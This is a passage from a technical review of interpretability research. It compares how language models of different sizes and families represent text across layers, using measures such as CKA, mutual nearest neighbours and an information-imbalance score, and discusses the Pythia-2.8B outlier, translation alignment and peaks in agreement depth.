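Predictability, by contrast, concerns which inputs lie close together, and a small update can change that considerably. For example, suppose two sentences have vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99. If a layer adds to each vector an update 0.1 times as long, with the two updates orthogonal to each other and to both vectors, each vector has a cosine of 0.995 with its earlier version, but the squared distance between the two sentences doubles. If other pairs of sentences receive more similar updates, the nearest neighbours may change. Conversely, a layer that rotated every vector by 90 degrees would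 have a cosine of 0 with the previous layer but would still predict that layer's neighbourhoods perfectly.

Training also changes which parts of a model predict each other. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) studies attention heads, the parallel units in the attention part of a layer. In an untrained Llama-3.1 8B, a linear map from one head's activations explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in another's on average. In the trained model, five well-chosen heads together explained 76 per cent of the variance in another head's keys, one type of activation. As OLMo-2 7B was trained, a head's best predictors shifted from heads in other layers to heads in its own. The study covers only parts of layers and does not compare model sizes, but in this model strong predictive links between layers became less common while those within a layer grew.

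Acevedo and colleagues measured II in both directions between whole layers of DeepSeek-V3 and of Llama3-8B. They gave each model English sentences and compared its first, central and last layers with all the others. The central layers predicted the other layers well, and the others predicted them about equally well. Late layers predicted early ones much better than early layers predicted late ones.

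Acevedo and colleagues conjecture that the last layers need both the concrete details of tokens, to choose the next word, and the meaning computed in the central layers. A compatible explanation may be that the residual stream at a late layer still holds what the early layers wrote to it, plus much more. The late layer should then predict the early one better than the reverse, just as a long random vector predicts a shorter one made from some of its components.

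The patterns in the two models are qualitatively similar, although DeepSeek-V3 has more than 80 times as many parameters. This comparison doesn't suggest that layers predict one another better in larger models, but it can't rule that out, because it covers only two models and they also differ in design and training data.

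## Do small and large models of one family build the same representations?

Small and large models of one family represent text in similar ways, and the similarity is usually highest between layers at the same relative depth. But models from unrelated families show much the same pattern, and in the family that best isolates size, similarity does not change smoothly with size.

### BERT-base and BERT-large

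BERT, an early transformer that learned by filling in hidden words, came in 12-layer (base) and 24-layer (large) versions. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared every layer of BERT-base with every layer of BERT-large, using CKA among other measures. The two models had substantially similar representations, and layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model, were more alike than layers at different relative depths.

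This similarity appeared mostly in comparisons of whole layers. Wu and colleagues also matched each component of a layer with the component of another layer that correlated with it most strongly. These correlations were strong between layers of the same model and much weaker between layers of different models.

Models of one family usually share their training data, which could explain why they resemble each other more than they resemble other models. Wu and colleagues could not test this by retraining the models on different data, but they compared untrained versions with random weights. Models within the GPT-2 or XLNet family were still more alike than models from different families. Some of the family resemblance therefore comes from the design. But trained and untrained models were mostly dissimilar, so training changes the representations a good deal.

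### Pythia and its outlier

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models intended for comparisons across sizes. The models share one basic design and saw the same data in the same order. Brown and colleagues used a bias-corrected version of CKA to compare Pythia-6.9B with three smaller members. They fed the models stretches of 1,024 tokens, recorded the residual stream after each layer and treated each token's vector as a separate data point. They averaged the scores over 1,000 samples of text.

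The early layers were very similar across sizes, including among models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suggest that early layers at every size join words and phrases that the tokenizer has split, such as "birthday party". The middle layers of the 1B and 1.4B models resembled those of the 6.9B model, but the middle layers of Pythia-2.8B were equally unlike those of all three.

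| Model | Layers | Components per attention head | Middle layers similar to those of 6.9B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 256 | Yes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 128 | Yes |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 80 | No |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 128 | (same model) |

Pythia-2.8B is not the most similar of the three to Pythia-6.9B, even though it is the closest in size and has the same number of layers. Brown and colleagues point to its attention heads, which use unusually short vectors for a model of its size. A difference in head size isn't enough to cause a mismatch, because the 1B model's heads are twice as large as the 6.9B model's and its middle layers still match. Perhaps only small heads cause a mismatch. Comparing the middle layers of the 410M model, whose heads are even smaller at 64 components, with those of the 6.9B model would help test this.

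In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) suggest a different cause, either a corrupted file or a failed training run. They left Pythia-2.8B out of a study of 43 models because its results were degenerate and out of line with those of neighbouring Pythia models. There is some evidence against a failed run. Brown and colleagues note that performance in the original Pythia evaluations improved consistently with size. The 2.8B model also looked ordinary when Kim and Lim measured how much adjacent layers depend on each other, although they measured it less than halfway through training.

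The low scores could also come partly from CKA itself. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, at middle layers, CKA made untrained models look more alike than trained ones. The paper attributes this to a few very large components, which dominate the score more in trained models. If Pythia-2.8B's large components differ from those of the other Pythia models, its CKA scores with those models could be low even if the rest of the representation agrees. A nearest-neighbour measure, or CKA with the extreme values cut off, would help settle this.

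The Pythia suite has two versions, one trained on a full collection of text and one trained on the same collection without duplicate documents. Brown and colleagues and Jalouzot and colleagues both used the 2.8B model trained without duplicates. Testing the 2.8B model trained on the full collection is a simple way to separate the effect of the design from that of the training run. If it also stands apart from its family, the design is the likelier cause.

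Whatever the explanation, these results don't support a smooth trend with size. Similarity to the 6.9B model drops at Pythia-2.8B, where it should be highest, and excluding Pythia-2.8B leaves only the 1B and 1.4B models, which are too close in size to establish a trend. The problem also affects the study by Lawson and colleagues of features shared between layers, in which 2.8B was the largest Pythia size. Brown and colleagues add that width, depth and prediction error all change together in this family, so even a smooth trend would not show which of them mattered.

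### From a shallow model to a deeper one

A fitted linear map tests more directly whether a large model contains something a small one lacks. Csordás and colleagues fitted a separate map from each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B, more than 1,300 maps in all. They needed two models with the same tokenizer so that the tokens matched, and they wanted models trained independently because a model distilled from another (trained to imitate its outputs) might resemble it for that reason alone.

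They scored the map from layer m of the small model to layer l of the large model by its relative error:

error(m, l) = ‖h_l − f(h_m)‖ / ‖h_l‖

Here h_m and h_l are the residual streams at the two layers and f is the fitted map. An error of 0 means perfect prediction.

Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if the deeper model did new kinds of computation, no layer of the smaller model would predict some of its layers well, and only about 28 of its 48 layers, as many as the smaller model has, would be easy to predict. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best throughout, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. They concluded that the deeper model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the shallow one, doing the same kind of computation in smaller steps. This agrees with their finding that skipping a later layer has little effect on the layers after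 it.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the position of the best match does not show how much the map has missed. Suppose a vector in the large model is the sum of two parts at right angles: one that the map reproduces exactly, and a new part, a fifth as long, that it misses. The relative error is about 0.20, which looks like a good fit. The new part makes up less than 4 per cent of the vector's squared length, but it could hold the result of a calculation that the small model cannot do.

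The formula can also make a fit look better than it is, because it divides by the full length of the vector without first subtracting the average. Transformer vectors tend to cluster around a common direction, which Csordás and colleagues give as the reason neighbouring layers have cosines close to 1. If the average vector accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length, a map that reproduces only the average has an error of 0.32, even though it predicts nothing about how one token differs from another.

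High error would also be hard to interpret, since a linear map can miss content that both models have but encode differently. A better test would take problems that only the larger model can solve and check whether the mapped vectors contain the information needed to solve them. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the result comes from one pair of models. Training the maps took 80 GPU-days, which is a practical reason for not testing more pairs.

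One of their own results suggests that a larger model can work differently from smaller models in the same family. In Qwen3-32B, the early layers seemed to make little use of what other layers had computed for earlier tokens. Then, at around layer 40, a single layer brought in most of the information from earlier tokens. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did not show this pattern.

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, looked for stretching with another method, optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. Every layer of the small model starts with an equal share, and every layer of the large model must receive an equal share. The method favors moving shares between layers whose components respond alike. When they compared shallower models with deeper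 ones, single layers of the shallower model spread their shares over several consecutive layers of the deeper one, with early layers matched to early layers and late layers to late ones.

The method itself causes some of the spreading. Llama-3.2 1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.2 3B has 28, so each layer of the smaller model has to be spread over at least two layers of the larger. The order is more informative because the method does not impose it, but it had only a small effect on prediction. Shah and Khosla used the matches to reconstruct one model's components from the other's on unseen prompts. For the two Llama models, the average correlation was 0.558 with the matched layers and 0.510 with the layers shuffled at random. For Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B, the averages were 0.510 and 0.494.

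Shah and Khosla also tried RSA and ordinary linear maps between pairs of layers, and neither showed the layers matching in order. The result for linear maps conflicts with that of Csordás and colleagues. The data may explain the difference, because Shah and Khosla averaged over the tokens of each prompt and had only about 2,000 prompts for fitting the maps, which is few for such wide vectors.

### The same order in unrelated models

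Layers at equal relative depth also match between models that different companies designed, so a match within a family does not by itself show that the large model is a stretched copy of the smaller one. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found this match in every pair of models they tried. They compared 24 models from five developers, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, including Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer. They fed each model 2,048 texts from the web, took the last token's vector at every layer and computed mKNN with ten neighbours for every pair of layers.

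In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours for an article about ice climbing. Many of these neighbours had little in common with the article except a closing invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. In this case, each model's layers resembled layers of the other model more than they resembled distant layers of their own.

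To test the pattern, Wolfram and Schein compared the average similarity of layers at corresponding depths with that of all other pairs. Neighbouring layers are alike, so the scores are not independent and an ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence. The researchers therefore cut each table of scores into small blocks and rearranged them at random 100,000 times, which kept the local similarity but scrambled the overall order. In every pair of models, this shuffling rarely produced a difference as large as the real one (the highest p-value was 0.005 with blocks of 5×5 layers and 0.015 with blocks of 10×10).

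Wolfram and Schein found that middle layers agreed across models about as well as early and late layers did. The models therefore seem to pass through similar intermediate arrangements, so the ordering does not seem to arise only because they start from the same text and end with similar predictions.

Layers at equal relative depth correspond only roughly, however. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers matched almost one to one, even though layer 15 is at a relative depth of 0.19 in the larger model and 0.47 in the smaller. The larger model's extra layers corresponded mostly to a short stretch in the middle of the smaller one, and the late layers were all fairly similar. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size need about the same number of layers to parse their input, while the more abstract work in the middle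 can take more or fewer layers.

The pattern also depends on the text. With random strings of characters, the early and late layers of all the models had similar representations regardless of depth, because they grouped strings by their last few characters. The middle layers of different models did not have similar representations.

Two models can also give a text the same neighbours but place them at different distances. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models with RSA on web text and found an average correlation of about 0.53 across all pairs of inputs. The correlation fell to 0.31 when they counted only pairs in which one text was among the nearest 20 per cent of the other's neighbours, and to about 0.10 with the nearest 0.5 per cent. Part of this drop may come from the narrower range of distances among close neighbours, which tends to lower a correlation. Still, two models that place broadly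 similar texts together may differ a good deal on the finer distinctions.

### Family and release date

Jalouzot and colleagues asked which properties of models go with similar representations. They studied 43 models from ten families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. The models included transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, which process text by updating a running summary instead of using attention. The researchers wrote a program to generate about 7,700 sentences with relative clauses and labelled each with 12 linguistic features, such as the type of clause and the frequency of particular words.

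For every layer, Jalouzot and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the distance between two sentences' vectors from the differences in their features. They shuffled one feature at a time and recorded how much accuracy the prediction lost. A large loss means the feature matters a lot to how the layer's representation is organised. The list of losses for all the features is the layer's "linguistic signature". To compare two models, they aligned the models' sequences of signatures with dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress one sequence to fit another.

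Release date was the strongest predictor of similarity between models, followed by family. Parameter count, depth and the amount of training data contributed less, and architecture type contributed little. Jalouzot and colleagues treat release date as a stand-in for the many changes in design and training that happened together over the years.

This is good evidence that a model's lineage matters, but the study may understate the effect of size. Jalouzot and colleagues excluded the 14M, 70M and 160M Pythia models, where size made the clearest difference, because they seemed too small to represent the structure of these sentences reliably. Time warping also removes most differences in pace, so a small model and a stretched version of it count as nearly the same. The signatures cover only 12 features of one kind of sentence, and two models could give these features equal weight and still differ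 in other ways.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used RSA to compare how six instruction-tuned models arrange emotions relative to one another. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B were the most similar of the 15 pairs, with a correlation of 0.919, which the paper interprets as a family signature that outweighs size. However, Jalouzot and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as a distilled family. If its 3B model learned partly by imitating a larger Llama model, the high correlation may reflect that training and would not show that independently trained models of different sizes form the same representation. The same problem affects Shah and Khosla's comparison of Llama-3.2 1B and 3B.

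Shah and Khosla's figures don't show a consistent family advantage either. Qwen2.5 0.5B matched Llama-3.2 3B slightly better (0.531) than it matched Qwen2.5 3B (0.510). The role of architecture is also unsettled. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* compared three models that process text from left to right with FLAN-T5's encoder, which processes it in both directions. The three models resembled each other more at middle layers than any of them resembled the encoder when similarity was measured by CKA, but a rank-based measure gave no clear answer. Jalouzot and colleagues studied only models that predict the next token, so their finding that architecture matters little may not extend to encoders.

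### Training time and random seeds

Small and large models may also differ because they are at different stages of learning when training ends. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) followed five Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. They used CKA to compare each layer's updates to the residual stream at each checkpoint with its updates at the end of training. After 20 per cent of training, the 2.8B model's average score was 0.7 for attention updates and 0.8 for MLP updates, while the 70M and 160M models scored about 0.5.

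Early layers reached their final state first at every model size. The larger models' layers settled faster on average because more of their later layers also settled early, while the small models' layers settled only towards the end of training. Layers that settled faster also tended to have weight matrices that used more of their available dimensions, although Diehl Martinez and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation.

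The highest scores come from Pythia-2.8B, the family's outlier, and they measure the updates rather than the residual stream, which may settle at a different rate. The scores also compare each model only with its own final state, so two models could both settle early and end up with quite different representations. The result still complicates comparisons between finished models, because a small model's layers may have only just stopped changing when training ended.

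Training is partly random, so even two models of the same size will differ. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by training nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each version had a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data.

By the end of training, models of the same size agreed only moderately on two sets of multiple-choice science questions. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.5. If two models chose each of four answers equally often, this kappa would mean they gave the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

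The representations looked more stable. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover seven kinds of information from them, including parts of speech and topic, and the results varied little between seeds. But a topic can be equally easy to recover from two models that place different texts close together, so these results do not establish how well the models' neighbourhoods match.

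Two of the ten training runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in prediction error and lower final accuracy. No other size had such outliers. Because a run can fail by chance, a single model of each size is weak evidence for or against a trend.

Comparisons between sizes need this kind of baseline. Suppose that a 1B and a 6.9B model had a similarity of 0.6. Size would seem to make a large difference if two 6.9B models with different seeds scored 0.9, but almost none if they scored 0.62. The repeated Pythia runs stop at 410 million parameters, and van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters that are not public. Even with larger repeated runs, the baseline could mislead. Pythia models of different sizes saw their data in the same order, while those with different seeds did not, so two sizes could come out more alike than two runs of the same size.

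## Do larger models predict each other, and other wordings of the same meaning, better?

Among the four models that Acevedo and colleagues compared, the larger ones matched a sentence with its translation better. It is less clear whether larger models predict each other better. Between a large model and a small one, prediction in the later layers works mostly in one direction, and by some measures the gain from size levels off early.

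### The evidence of 2024

Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that larger image classifiers resembled each other more than smaller ones did. Huh and colleagues extended this to 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and data. They showed every model the same photographs of places and grouped the models by how many tasks they solved on a standard benchmark. The most capable models resembled each other most, as measured by mKNN.

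In their best-known result, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted ordinary web text, the more closely its neighbourhoods of captions matched a vision model's neighbourhoods of pictures, and the relation was nearly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement. Some of it probably comes from what captions leave out, since more detailed captions raised the scores in a separate test.

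Both tests rank models by capability, which grows with size but also with better data and training. They also use a symmetric measure, so they can't show whether a capable model predicts a weaker one better than the reverse.

### One sentence in two languages

Acevedo and colleagues tested the idea within language, where the two inputs share more content than a picture and its caption do. They used 1,000 to 3,000 pairs of sentences from novels, matching English with Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian. They averaged the vectors of the last 20 tokens of each sentence and computed II between the two languages at every layer of one model. When they shuffled the translations so that each English sentence had the wrong partner, II was close to 1 at every layer. A low II therefore depends on the pairing of the sentences, not on a general likeness between English and Spanish text.

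Representing a sentence by the average of 20 tokens, rather than by the last token alone, raised the highest mKNN between English and Italian in DeepSeek-V3 from about 0.1 to about 0.4. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a sentence is spread over many tokens. The last-token figure alone would understate how similarly DeepSeek-V3, the largest of these models, represents a sentence and its translation.

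To test the effect of size, they ran the English and Italian sentences through Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and through DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Larger models had lower II, mostly in the inner layers, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest. The four curves had similar shapes, though the lowest point came slightly earlier in the larger models.

It makes sense that size should matter most in the inner layers. The first layers represent little beyond the words themselves, and an English sentence shares few words with its Italian translation, however large the model. The last layers have to predict the next token in one particular language. The layers in between can represent the meaning that the two sentences share, and a more capable model could do this better.

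The Llama 3 models are a fairly good test of size because they share one design and one tokenizer. However, the 1B and 3B models are distilled Llama 3.2 models. If distillation gave them better representations than they would have learned without it, the comparison understates the effect of size.

A larger model may also be better at Italian. Acevedo and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving one model, Qwen3-8B, translations into twelve languages. Languages with more text on the web tended to have a lower minimum II with English (a correlation of −0.86). This figure excludes Chinese, because the researchers consider its web estimate far too low. With Chinese included, the correlation is −0.56. Since they used only one model, exposure to a language seems to matter separately from model size. If larger models learn more from the limited Italian text in their training data, II would fall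 with size for Italian and might fall less for a pair of languages that even small models handle well.

Acevedo and colleagues also measured how well the last token's vector predicts the vectors of earlier tokens in a sentence. In the first layers of DeepSeek-V3, the last token was uninformative about tokens as few as five places back. In deeper layers, the tokens became much more informative about each other, and far more so in DeepSeek-V3 than in Llama3-8B. Perhaps each token in a large model carries more of the whole sentence's meaning, so the average over 20 tokens summarizes it better. This is only a guess from two models, but it fits the finding that both had stronger links between tokens in English than in Italian.

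### The same text in two models

Acevedo and colleagues tested whether different models agree with each other, which doesn't follow from better matching of translations inside each model. They gave identical English sentences to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8B and computed II in both directions between layers at the same relative depth.

II was very small in the first layers, then rose to a small peak at a relative depth of about 0.1. It was lowest between that peak and the middle of the networks, where the two models predicted each other about equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3's representations predicted Llama3-8B's far better than the reverse.

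Acevedo and colleagues take the near-perfect agreement of the first layers as a sign that the two models have very similar word embeddings (the vectors they assign to tokens before any processing), but the layers might agree without this. If two models gave every word a random vector and represented each sentence as the average of its words' vectors, sentences with many words in common would lie close together in both models. The two sets of neighbourhoods would then match quite well even though the models' word vectors were unrelated. The peak at 0.1 and the agreement after it are more informative, because by then the models have begun to process the text in their own ways.

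The gap in the second half could arise simply because layers at equal relative depth in two models may not be at the same stage of processing. Within a single model, late layers predict early ones better than the reverse. If Llama3-8B were at an earlier stage than DeepSeek-V3 at a relative depth of 0.75, for example, that alone could give DeepSeek-V3 an advantage. Acevedo and colleagues tested this by holding one layer of one model fixed and comparing it with every layer of the other. DeepSeek-V3's last layer predicted each layer of Llama3-8B better than that layer predicted DeepSeek-V3's last layer. This was true even of Llama3-8B's last layer, and there is no later layer to compare, so a difference in stage can't be the whole explanation.

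But which model predicts the other better also depends on the depth of the layers compared. Llama3-8B's last layer predicted the early layers of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 better than those layers predicted it. DeepSeek-V3's layers became the better predictors only from around the middle of the model.

The agreement also holds across languages. When DeepSeek-V3 read the Hungarian translations and Llama3-8B read the English originals, the central layers of each model still predicted the other model best, and the first layers predicted very poorly. Shared words can't explain this agreement, though they can explain agreement in the first layers when both models read the same text.

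### What a one-way gap means

When II is low in only one direction, the model that is easier to predict has merged or left out distinctions that the other model keeps.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, 100 on each of ten topics, half in the past tense and half in the present. A small model groups them by topic and orders them at random within each topic. A large model first separates them by tense, then groups them by topic within each tense.

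A sentence's nearest neighbour in the large model has the same topic and tense. In the small model, that neighbour is one of the 99 other sentences on the topic, with an average rank of 50, so II from large to small is 0.10. The nearest neighbour in the small model also has the same topic, but about half the time it has the other tense, and the large model then ranks it behind all 499 other sentences in the original sentence's tense. Averaged over both cases, its rank in the large model is about 277, so II from small to large is 0.56. The large model therefore predicts neighbours in the small model much better than the reverse. In this example, mKNN with ten neighbours would be about 0.10, which doesn't show that the large model's arrangement contains the small one's.

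A one-way gap shows that one model's vectors encode distinctions that the other's do not, but those distinctions could be useless. In the same example, replacing the tense of each sentence with the result of a coin toss would leave every number above unchanged. DeepSeek-V3's vectors are also wider than Llama3-8B's, so they have more room for variation of any kind. DeepSeek-V3's lower II between translations is better evidence that some of what it adds concerns meaning, but this advantage is largest in the inner layers, while the gap between the two models is in the second half.

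Huh and colleagues anticipated something like this when discussing how their hypothesis might fail. They suggested that a representation with less information would align with a richer one only up to a limit set by the information the inputs share and by each model's capacity. On this view, two large models could predict each other well while a small model predicted both poorly. Testing this would take at least two large models and two small ones, but Acevedo and colleagues compared one large model with one small one.

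### What else differs between the two models

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8B differ in much more than size, and even the difference in size depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel subnetworks. It has 84 times as many parameters as Llama3-8B in total, but it uses about 37 billion for any one token, which is less than five times Llama3-8B's total.

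The amount of training data can also affect agreement. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. Their agreement on translated sentences, measured by CKA at the last layer, grew steadily as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. If larger models are also trained on more text, higher agreement between them could therefore come from the data rather than their size.

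The tokenizer also affects how similarly a model represents translations. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared four multilingual tokenizers with vocabularies of the same size. Those built from fewer languages gave translations substantially more similar representations in the early to middle layers, apparently because each language got a larger share of the vocabulary. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have different tokenizers, so this could account for some of DeepSeek-V3's lead on translations, but not for the trend among the three Llama models.

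Comparing Llama3-8B with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would remove most of these differences. If the larger model still predicted the smaller one much better in the second half, size would be the most likely cause.

### Larger vision models

In their later experiment with pictures and captions, Acevedo and colleagues did vary size within one family, DINOv2, a set of vision models trained without labels. Each photograph had five human-written captions, which they joined into one description. They compared DeepSeek-V3 at a relative depth of about 0.6, where it matched translations well, with every layer of the vision model.

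The lowest II from captions to pictures was 0.15 for the small DINOv2 model and 0.10 for both the base and large models. Half of II is roughly the neighbour's average relative position in the list, so a photograph's nearest neighbour by caption was, on average, about 7.5 per cent of the way down its list of neighbours by picture with the small model and 5 per cent with the other two. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that agreement may level off once a vision model has enough capacity.

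This is plausible, but the comparison covers only three sizes, and Meta distilled all three models from a larger DINOv2 model. The base and large models may match the captions equally well because both closely imitate the same teacher.

These figures also cover only one direction. From pictures to captions, the lowest II for the large model was 0.30, three times the value in the other direction. So here too, prediction works better in one direction than the other, and a vision model that has stopped improving as a target may still have room to improve as a predictor.

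Across model families, larger models did not reliably have lower II. The largest vision model in the study, image-gpt-large, has 1.4 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million for the large DINOv2. Its lowest II was about 0.40 from captions to pictures and 0.60 in reverse, much worse than DINOv2. It also did worse at matching two pictures of the same kind of object. Image-gpt-large learned by predicting the next piece of an image, as a language model predicts the next token, and training method seems to matter more here than size.

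### Twenty-three models in five families

In the widest test of size across separately trained language models, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 207 pairs of models, each pair from two different families. The 23 models came from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families and had 160 million to 32 billion parameters.

Most of their work concerns how activations affect a model's output. For each of 1,456 common English words, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that point or later in the text. Two models agree if words with similar directions in one also have similar directions in the other. They also compared ordinary activations, because these directions are not representations in the usual sense. For this comparison, they averaged each word's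 activation vectors at the end of text snippets that finish with it.

At a relative depth of 0.87, the average CKA, corrected so that unrelated models score 0, was 0.78 for the word directions and 0.76 for the activations. Much of the 0.78 doesn't depend on what the layers learned. When Murphy and Brostow gave the layers random weights but kept the trained vectors that score each word at the output, the word directions still had a CKA of 0.57.

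To estimate the effect of size, they fitted a line to the 207 pairs:

A(i, j) = a(family of i, family of j) + γ · (log₁₀ N_i + log₁₀ N_j) / 2

Here A is the agreement between models i and j, N is a model's parameter count, and a is a separate constant for each pair of families. The constants account for whatever makes, say, Llama and Qwen models alike at every size, so γ reflects only changes of size within families. Agreement is expected to rise by γ when both models become ten times larger, and by half as much when only one does.

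For the word directions, γ was 0.052 under CKA and 0.068 under mKNN, rescaled so that chance is 0. The mKNN score for ordinary activations also increased, but the estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.006 to 0.113. CKA scores rose mostly below about 1 billion parameters, then levelled off. Under mKNN, the larger models in each of the five families tended to agree more with the other families.

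These effects are modest. Gemma-3 models of every size scored between 0.66 and 0.71 under CKA, at least 0.07 below the overall average, so being a Gemma-3 model affected the score more than a tenfold difference in size did.

The levelling off may be compatible with the steady fall of II in the Llama 3 models, the smallest of which already has 1 billion parameters, because the two studies compared different things. Murphy and Brostow compared single words in late layers of different models. Acevedo and colleagues compared whole sentences in two languages within one model and found the largest gains in the inner layers. As models grow, they may keep improving at matching sentences after the relations between common words have largely settled.

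The trend did not hold among 14 self-supervised vision models from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, where larger models agreed slightly less with the language models on word directions. I give this result little weight because the vision models had no output words of their own. Murphy and Brostow had to add a classifier to each one, and models with random weights then agreed with the language models more than the trained ones did.

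### Topics and details

None of these results shows that large models agree about fine distinctions of meaning. Among the 16 models Wu and Khosla studied, the correlation of distances was about 0.53 overall but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Because the 0.10 is a correlation between rankings of distances, it can't be compared with an mKNN of 0.10, which would mean that the models had a tenth of their neighbours in common.

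The result also doesn't show whether agreement grows with model size, because Wu and Khosla did not sort the pairs by size. Half of their 16 models are encoders such as BERT, and none has more than 7 billion parameters. Agreement can be weakest among close neighbours and still grow there as models get larger. Wu and Khosla point out that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found roughly this pattern for language and vision models after correcting the scores for width and choice of layer.

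In their tests with altered sentences, the correlation fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 when one model received the original sentences and the other received paraphrases. It fell to 0.22 when the second model received the original words in scrambled order. So the models respond to more than vocabulary, and this sensitivity develops with depth. In the first layer, scrambled sentences agreed with the originals better than paraphrases did, but this reversed within the early layers.

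Of the other changes of meaning, only negation greatly reduced agreement between the models. Wu and Khosla took pairs such as "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president" and gave one sentence to each model. Agreement was almost as high as when both models received the same sentence. Reversing the order of events in a short story also made little difference. But across 750 pairs such as "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel", giving one sentence to each model lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18.

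A model can match a sentence with its translation without representing who did what to whom, because two sentences from different parts of a novel usually differ in topic, characters and setting. II between translations could therefore fall with size because larger models represent these relations more consistently, or only because they connect Italian content words with English ones more reliably. To distinguish these explanations, one could add some translations with the roles exchanged and test whether larger models more often place a sentence closer to its correct translation than to the altered one.

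## Does the depth of strongest agreement move as models grow?

A peak at layer 8 of a 16-layer model is at a relative depth of 0.50. A peak at layer 14 of a 32-layer model is six layers later, but its relative depth is only 0.44. Researchers who report that a peak moves earlier in larger models usually mean relative depth. By that measure, a peak that stays at layer 8 while the model doubles from 16 layers to 32 also moves earlier, from 0.50 to 0.25.

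Studies also measure different kinds of peak. Some look for the layer where two representations agree best. Others look for the layer where a representation has the most dimensions, or where a simple classifier can most easily read some fact from it. These other peaks can move while the layer of best agreement stays the same, and they provide most of the evidence that peaks come earlier in larger models.

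### A broad minimum

The most direct evidence is Acevedo and colleagues' English–Italian comparison. Across models from Llama 3 1B to DeepSeek-V3, II between a sentence and its translation was lowest at a slightly earlier relative depth in the larger models. The shift is small, and the 1B model has only 16 layers, so moving its minimum by one layer changes the relative depth by 0.06.

The minimum is also broad. In DeepSeek-V3 it lies near the middle of the network, and II stays very low from there to a relative depth of about 0.9. The lowest point of such a flat curve can move a long way for a slight reason. Suppose that II near its minimum follows

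II(x) = c + 0.5 (x − m)²

where x is relative depth and m is the position of the minimum. Now suppose that a larger model has lower II at every layer, with a slightly greater improvement in the earlier layers, so that the curve gains a small upward slope of 0.1x. The minimum moves to m − 0.1, a tenth of the model's depth, although II at the old and new positions differs by only 0.005.

When Acevedo and colleagues recomputed II on random halves of their sentences, the values barely changed. The heights of the curves are therefore reliable, but the location of the lowest point is less certain when a curve is nearly flat.

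Among their vision models, the depth of strongest agreement varied with training method, not size. Agreement between captions and pictures was strongest at the last layer in all three sizes of DINOv2, but at a relative depth of about 0.4 in image-gpt-large. The same contrast appeared without any text, when Acevedo and colleagues compared two pictures of the same kind of object. II fell until the last layer in DINOv2, whereas in image-gpt-large it reached a minimum of about 0.65 at a relative depth of 0.42, then rose to about 0.85. Like a language model, image-gpt-large is trained to predict the next piece of its input, which would favor representing details again near the last layer.

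The depth of strongest agreement also depends on which representations researchers compare. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8B agreed best on identical English text between relative depths of about 0.1 and 0.5, partly before the region where DeepSeek-V3 best matched translations. It is therefore too simple to describe each model as having a single "layer of agreement" that moves forwards or backwards with scale.

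### The peak in intrinsic dimension

A layer's activations may have thousands of components, few of which vary independently. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. Points along a wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire winds through a room.

One can estimate it from distances between neighbours. If points fill d dimensions evenly, the number within a distance r grows as r to the power d. To take in twice as many neighbours, one must therefore go farther out by a factor of about

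r₂ₖ / rₖ ≈ 2^(1/d)

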